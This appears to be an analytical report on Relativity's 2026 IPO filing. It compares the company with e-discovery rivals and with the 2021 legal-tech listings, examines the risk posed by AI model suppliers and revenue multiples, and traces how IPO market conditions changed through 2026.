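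DISCO, another e-discovery company, has an AI called Cecilia that answers questions about a document collection with citations, builds timelines and can tag documents from written instructions. The three companies' products are hard to tell apart from their descriptions, as one would expect if their abilities come largely from language models that all three can obtain. That similarity leaves the companies to compete mainly on price, reliability and service.

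Harvey's assistant helps with legal research, drafting and the analysis of documents that lawyers upload. Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion in December 2025, according to The Daily Upside, about twice the reported $4 billion target for Relativity's IPO. If lawyers came to work mainly in Harvey, and Harvey drew its evidence from Everlaw, Relativity could lose new matters even though Harvey does not run an e-discovery platform. But Harvey is more exposed to general models than Relativity is. It depends on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, scored 90.9 percent on Harvey's own test of legal work.

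### Suppliers that could become rivals

OpenAI supplies the models behind Relativity's AI products and is a partner through ChatGPT Enterprise. In June 2026, it hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to build products for the legal sector, according to ComplexDiscovery. Microsoft runs the cloud service Relativity uses to reach those models, and competes with Relativity through Purview. Anthropic and Google connect to Relativity but also sell tools that do some of the same jobs.

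Anthropic plays down the conflict. Its associate general counsel, Mark Pike, called the May launch "a better together story" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, and said other legal technology companies would benefit from the plug-ins. They may well benefit for now, but Anthropic went from one contract tool to 12 legal plug-ins in less than four months, so its current range is a poor guide to what it will sell by the time Relativity lists.

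A supplier could harm Relativity without launching an e-discovery product. If OpenAI raised its prices, Relativity would have to absorb the increase until customers' contracts came up for renewal, because its AI is now part of the standard price. If OpenAI kept its best model for its own legal product, aiR for Review might fall behind. Competition between model makers limits both risks, because Relativity could switch to Claude, Gemini or a model it runs itself. It would then have to repeat its accuracy tests, and customers might need to adjust their instructions. In September Relativity still listed only OpenAI models, so it had not yet spread this risk among suppliers as Harvey had.

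Thomson Reuters has gone further and spent $40 million training its own model on decades of legal material that it owns. That is slightly less than the estimated yearly interest on Relativity's term loan, so cost alone would not stop Relativity from doing something similar. A lack of usable data might, because the many documents it holds are its customers' confidential evidence, and few law firms would let a vendor train a model on their clients' emails.

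Anthropic updated its S-1 on 10 November, and Law360's *What Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals About Legal Tech Ties* reported that the new version gave some details of Anthropic's connections with legal technology companies. In its own S-1, Relativity would have to describe its competition and, if its dependence on OpenAI were a material risk, discuss that too. Investors could then see whether Relativity names its AI suppliers as competitors, and whether the cost of running their models is growing faster than its revenue.

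## Was 2026 a good time for a legal software company to go public?

March 2026 was a bad time to sell shares in a legal software company, but a reasonable time to start preparing an IPO. Investors were avoiding software shares, and the war with Iran had almost stopped new listings. IPOs resumed in April, and in November Anthropic completed the largest one ever. It is much less clear whether investors wanted ordinary software companies again, and no legal technology company appears to have listed since Relativity announced its filing.

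### The three companies that listed in 2021

Relativity's IPO would be the first by a legal technology company since 2021 (Ambrogi, 2026, *Data Intelligence Company Relativity Confidentially Files for IPO*). Intapp and LegalZoom listed on 30 June that year, and DISCO on 21 July. DISCO competes directly with Relativity in e-discovery, but the other two are less comparable. Intapp sells software that law firms, accountants and financial firms use to run their businesses, and LegalZoom sells online services such as company registration and estate planning.

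Demand was strong in 2021. DISCO raised its price range two days before listing, then sold its 7 million shares above the new range, at $32, according to Renaissance Capital's *Legal software provider CS Disco prices IPO at $32* (2021). The shares traded at $42.59 on the first afternoon, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DISCO Announces IPO Pricing* (2021). LegalZoom (2021) sold 19.1 million shares at $28, also above its range. They opened at $36.75, valuing the company at $7 billion, according to Malay Mail's *Online legal services firm LegalZoom jumps 31pc in debut, valued at US$7b* (2021). Intapp's *Prospectus* gives a price of $26 for its 10.5 million shares, within its range.

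| | DISCO | Intapp | LegalZoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 2021 | $32 | $26 | $28 |
| Value at listing | Nearly $2.4 billion | About $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Share price, November 2026 | $6.03 | $45.10 | About $4.70 |
| Market value, November 2026 | $391 million | About $3.5 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| Change from offer price | −81% | +73% | −83% |

The values at listing are not strictly comparable. Those for Intapp and LegalZoom, from Renaissance Capital's *Software provider Intapp sets terms for $278 million IPO* (2021) and its report on LegalZoom's pricing (2021), include shares that employees could acquire later. Axios' *Relativity IPO would test battered software market* puts DISCO at $2.4 billion, which probably reflects the first day's trading. At the $32 offer price, that value would have required about 75 million shares, and DISCO had only 63 million at the end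 of 2025.

Three of the November figures are estimates. LegalZoom's share price on 10 November was about $4.70, because Byerly (2026) reported in *Citigroup Issues Pessimistic Forecast for LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Stock Price* that Citigroup's $5.50 target was 16.65 percent higher. LegalZoom's market value assumes that the company still has the roughly 190 million shares implied by its $7 billion value in 2021. Intapp's market value is the 25 November share price from Earnings Feed's *INTA* multiplied by the number of shares implied by its market value in October.

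An investor who put $1,000 into each of the three companies at its offer price would have had about $2,090 left in November 2026, a loss of 30 percent. More than four-fifths of the remaining value would have been in Intapp.

### Why DISCO lost 90 percent of its value

By the time Relativity filed, DISCO was worth about 90 percent less than at its listing, according to Axios, a drop that would have left it worth about $240 million. Its revenue had grown from about $114 million in 2021 to $156.8 million in 2025, but investors were paying much less for each dollar of revenue. DISCO was worth about 21 times its 2021 revenue at listing and about 1.5 times its 2025 revenue by March 2026.

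Investors in 2021 paid for growth that soon slowed. DISCO's revenue rose by about two-thirds that year, but by only about 2 percent in 2023. DISCO (2026) warns that its revenue depends on customers' usage, which varies with the timing of their legal matters, and that a shortage of large matters could hurt it.

DISCO was also losing money. In 2025 it had $117 million left after the direct costs of its services, but spent about $166 million on research, sales and administration, including $9.2 million on shareholder litigation. The company had made major redundancies, and its founder, Kiwi Camara, had left, according to Legal IT Insider's *Relativity files for IPO*.

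Fear of AI explains only the last part of the fall. DISCO's highest share price in the year to early November 2026 was $9.11, so its shares were already more than 70 percent below their offer price before Anthropic released its legal plug-in at the end of January. Technology shares were also generally more expensive in 2021. Even in 2025, investors were far less interested in risky companies than during the 2020–2021 boom, according to the law firm WSGR's *2025 Technology and Life Sciences IPO Report*.

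Relativity shares some of DISCO's weaknesses. It charges mainly for data and depends on large matters, although its subscriptions and many law firm customers should make its revenue steadier. It would also be selling shares to more sceptical investors than DISCO did, so the price would probably depend less on expectations of rapid growth. But Relativity owes about $720 million and has to pay interest even in a year with few large lawsuits, whereas DISCO had almost no debt and about $115 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025.

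DISCO's results in 2026 were more encouraging for Relativity. In February DISCO announced a single price per gigabyte that includes its AI, much as Relativity had done four months earlier. DISCO then reported revenue growth of 14 percent in the first quarter (DISCO, 2026) and 13 percent in the second (DISCO, *Total Revenue of $43.1 Million, A Year Over Year Increase of 13%*, 2026).

Walen (2026) reported in *CS Disco (NYSE:LAW) Releases Earnings Results* that DISCO's third-quarter revenue was $45.3 million, up 15 percent excluding a contingent matter from the year before. Including that matter, revenue grew 11 percent from the $40.9 million that DISCO (2025) had reported. The company also roughly broke even on adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings that leaves out interest, tax, employees' share awards and some other costs. Its shares rose about 17 percent on the day of the report.

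An e-discovery company could therefore include AI in its standard price and still grow, even as Anthropic and Google moved into legal work. But DISCO is small and may have grown partly by taking customers from Relativity.

### How much revenue would justify $4 billion?

Investors often compare software companies by their revenue multiple, which is market value divided by annual revenue. Relativity has not disclosed its revenue, and there is no dated outside estimate to use instead. The table therefore shows how much revenue Relativity would need, at each company's November multiple, to be worth the $4 billion that unnamed sources gave Bloomberg as its value in March.

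| | Annual revenue | Revenue multiple | Revenue Relativity would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intapp | About $610 million | 5.7 | About $700 million |
| DISCO | About $172 million | 2.3 | About $1.75 billion |
| LegalZoom | About $800 million | 1.1 | About $3.6 billion |

DISCO's revenue is the total for the four quarters to September 2026. LegalZoom's is the midpoint of its 2026 forecast, from StockStory's *LegalZoom’s (NASDAQ:LZ) Q2 CY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). Intapp's is $610 million, four times the $152.5 million for the quarter to June that Walen (2026) reported in *Intapp (NASDAQ:INTA) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*. Intapp's cloud subscriptions were worth $515.3 million a year in September and made up 85 percent of its recurring revenue, which implies a similar total of about $606 million.

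The highest of the three estimates is five times the lowest, so this method can't show whether $4 billion was a fair price. But if Relativity's revenue is below about $700 million, a $4 billion price would require investors to value each dollar of it more highly than they value a dollar of Intapp's.

Growth seems to explain much of the difference between the multiples. Intapp's subscription revenue rose 29 percent in the quarter to September (Edgeman, 2026, *Intapp (NASDAQ:INTA) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.04 EPS*). Its existing cloud customers were spending 23 percent more than a year earlier, after counting those who left. LegalZoom's revenue rose only 6.6 percent in the second quarter, and its shares fell 13.9 percent when it cut its forecast for the year.

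Profit appears to matter less, at least among these three. Intapp was making a net loss of about 7 percent of revenue. LegalZoom had the lowest multiple, even though it was the only one making a net profit, of about 2 percent of revenue (Walen, 2026, *LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Issues Earnings Results, Meets Estimates*). Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but Relativity would probably need to show good growth as well as profits to get a high price.

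Cash and debt also affect the comparison. If DISCO still had the $115 million in cash it held at the end of 2025, investors were valuing the rest of the company at about $277 million, or 1.6 times revenue. At that multiple, Relativity would need about $2.5 billion of revenue to be worth $4 billion including debt.

The date of the sale could matter as much as the choice of comparison, because a company with the same accounts could be worth less than half as much in a bad month as in a good one. Intapp's shares traded as low as $19.01 during the year to October 2026. At that price, its multiple would have been about 2.4, and Relativity would have needed about $1.7 billion of revenue, instead of $700 million, to be worth $4 billion.

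### The market when Relativity filed

In early February 2026, investors sold software shares heavily after Anthropic's plug-in release, and recent IPOs were hit hard. Figma, a design software company that had listed the year before, was trading 32 percent below its IPO price. The cybersecurity companies SailPoint and Netskope were 35 and 50 percent below theirs, according to IFR's *‘Software-mageddon’ underlines the K-shaped environment for tech bankers* (2026). Later that month, 75 percent of the technology companies that had listed in 2025 were below their IPO prices, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Unease Derails Big Year for Tech IPOs* (2026).

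These losses make the next IPO harder. A fund manager who lost a third of their money on Figma will want a lower price for Relativity, or may not buy at all. Bankers also price new shares partly by looking at similar companies, so if DISCO and Intapp fall 15 percent during a roadshow, investors will expect Relativity's price to fall too.

Liftoff Mobile, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, had trouble going public just before Relativity filed. It planned to sell 25.4 million shares at $26 to $30 each, but its owner, the private equity firm Blackstone, postponed the sale at the last minute. Liftoff formally withdrew the offering on 17 February, according to Renaissance Capital's *Mobile app adtech firm Liftoff Mobile officially withdraws $711 million IPO* (2026).

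Liftoff is a useful comparison because its offering was almost the same size as the $750 million reported for Relativity. It also had a private equity owner, and Goldman Sachs was one of its banks. Liftoff had revenue of $634 million in the year to September 2025, so it was large and established enough to list. But advertising software faces different competition from e-discovery, so Liftoff's failed offering does not show that investors would have rejected Relativity.

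Conditions for going public worsened when the US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. New US listings mostly stopped, as Strom (2026) reported in *Capital Markets Lawyers Wait for Windows of War Calm to Pounce*. Relativity announced its filing less than three weeks after the bombing began.

A company that files confidentially does not have to sell shares at the prices on the day it files. Relativity filed in March and, even on a fast schedule, could not have listed until about late June. If it had waited for the market to recover before submitting a draft, it would then have had to spend about three months in SEC review while other companies sold their shares. Filing in March cost Relativity some legal and accounting fees and gave it a chance to sell later in the year if conditions improved.

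### From the April reopening to Anthropic's listing

Conditions improved quickly after a ceasefire with Iran. Five large companies listed in the US on 16 and 17 April and together raised more than $5 billion. Their shares rose by an average of 36.5 percent on the first day. Four more companies planned to raise another $1.9 billion the following week.

One of the five, the military drone maker Aevex, sped up its roadshow to sell its shares during the truce. Bob Hayward, a lawyer who worked on two of the offerings, told Strom that companies must be "ready to move at a moment's notice". Relativity could not have moved that quickly in April, because it was probably waiting for its first comments from SEC staff.

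The April IPOs are good evidence that investors were buying new shares again, but weak evidence that they wanted shares in software companies. A war makes a drone manufacturer more attractive to investors, but it doesn't do the same for a company that stores evidence for lawsuits. The large first-day gains also suggest that the companies sold their shares cheaply. If Relativity had sold $750 million of shares and they had risen 36.5 percent on their first day of trading, the buyers would have gained about $274 million that might have gone to Relativity or its owners.

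Some of the later listings were also in businesses unlike Relativity's. The data centre operator Csquare went public in July. Its revenue grew 25.6 percent in the third quarter, but it lost $88.1 million, according to Sanders (2026). The womenswear company Reformation raised $210.9 million in July at the bottom of its price range, as Law360's *Permira-Backed Reformation Prices $210.9M IPO* reported. Investors were therefore willing to buy shares in different kinds of company, though not always at the price the sellers wanted.

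SpaceX, which owns an AI business as well as its rocket business, also listed in 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with a share sale more than 100 times the size reported for Relativity's.

Anthropic's success did not necessarily help software companies. Investors who expect AI models to replace much of today's software have a reason to buy Anthropic and avoid companies like Relativity. In February, IFR had called this split a "K-shaped" market, in which AI companies rise while older software companies fall. It suggested that the design company Canva would be the real test for software IPOs. The Anthropic and SpaceX listings can't serve as that test. Csquare's can't either, because AI increases demand for data centres.

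Share prices are a better guide to how investors felt about legal software by the autumn. By late October, Intapp's shares had more than doubled from their low for the year. They fell 8.9 percent on 27 October after a weak forecast, but had regained about half of that loss by 25 November. DISCO's market value rose from about $240 million in March to $391 million in early November. LegalZoom's shares did not recover, and they fell again on 5 November, the day after it reported results, according to StockStory's *Why LegalZoom (LZ) shares are trading lower today* (2026).

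The difference may be because Intapp and DISCO sell to law firms with complicated needs, while many of LegalZoom's customers want a simple document that a general AI model could draft. Intapp also sells a product that controls which of a firm's data other companies' AI tools can access. If investors make this distinction, it should help Relativity, whose customers also need tight control over their data. Relativity might therefore have found buyers for its shares more easily in November than in March, but by November it still had not filed publicly.

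### Which predictions held up?

When Relativity announced its filing, a software investor told Axios that any software company trying to list in the next six months faced a "very rough road". Relativity did not list in that time, but this is weak evidence for the prediction. The company may have stayed private because investors offered too little, or because it never planned to list so soon. The April reopening would contradict a prediction about companies in general, but the investor was talking only about software.

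Bankers were more hopeful. They told Axios that a software company could still go public if it had its own data, growing use of its AI and high gross retention. Gross retention is the share of one year's revenue that a company keeps from the same customers the next year, excluding any increases in their spending. A high figure suggests that customers are not leaving for an AI model.

Axios thought Relativity met the first condition because it "has data", but the documents on its platform belong to its customers. Relativity can say that customers use its AI, but the revenue from that use is hard to measure now that the standard price includes it. It has not published its retention rate. Relativity may meet the bankers' conditions, but nobody outside the company can check until it files publicly. Intapp's recovery fits the bankers' argument fairly well, since its customers were spending more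 and its AI products were selling.

Artificial Lawyer saw reasons for caution, including the poor record of earlier legal technology IPOs, the possibility of an AI crash and nervousness about private credit, but thought these might matter less for a company as stable and profitable as Relativity. Private credit was already less of a concern for Relativity, which had replaced its private loan in January. Artificial Lawyer also expected US share markets to recover quickly from any falls, and the demand for new shares in April and November supports that.

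The argument about profits is harder to judge because Relativity's accounts are private. LegalZoom shows that a profitable company can still have a very low share price if investors doubt its growth. Stability may have helped Relativity by allowing it to wait to go public. Artificial Lawyer guessed that the company would use money from an IPO to buy other businesses, but Relativity bought Gavel in June without an IPO.

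In the Wall Street Journal's February report, investors and dealmakers expected a few enormous IPOs to dominate the year while most private technology companies waited. Events bore out this prediction more clearly than any other. Anthropic's sale alone raised about 16 times as much as the five April deals combined.

Legal IT Insider expected other legal technology companies to watch Relativity's IPO as a test of what investors would pay. It named Clio, which sells law firm management software and was valued at $5 billion, along with Harvey, Ironclad, Filevine, EvenUp, Legora and Everlaw. Legaltech Hub's *Relativity's IPO Filing* similarly argued that the whole sector was under pressure. By early December Relativity had not gone public, and none of the other companies appears to have done so either.

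Clio and Everlaw may not be in a hurry to go public. Clio raised $500 million privately in 2025, more than twice what DISCO raised in its IPO. Strom reported that private funding had helped to delay IPOs across the economy, and that the number of private companies worth over $1 billion had risen from about 1,000 at the end of 2021 to 1,582 at the end of 2025. Waiting would also let Everlaw read Relativity's S-1 before deciding whether to publish its own.
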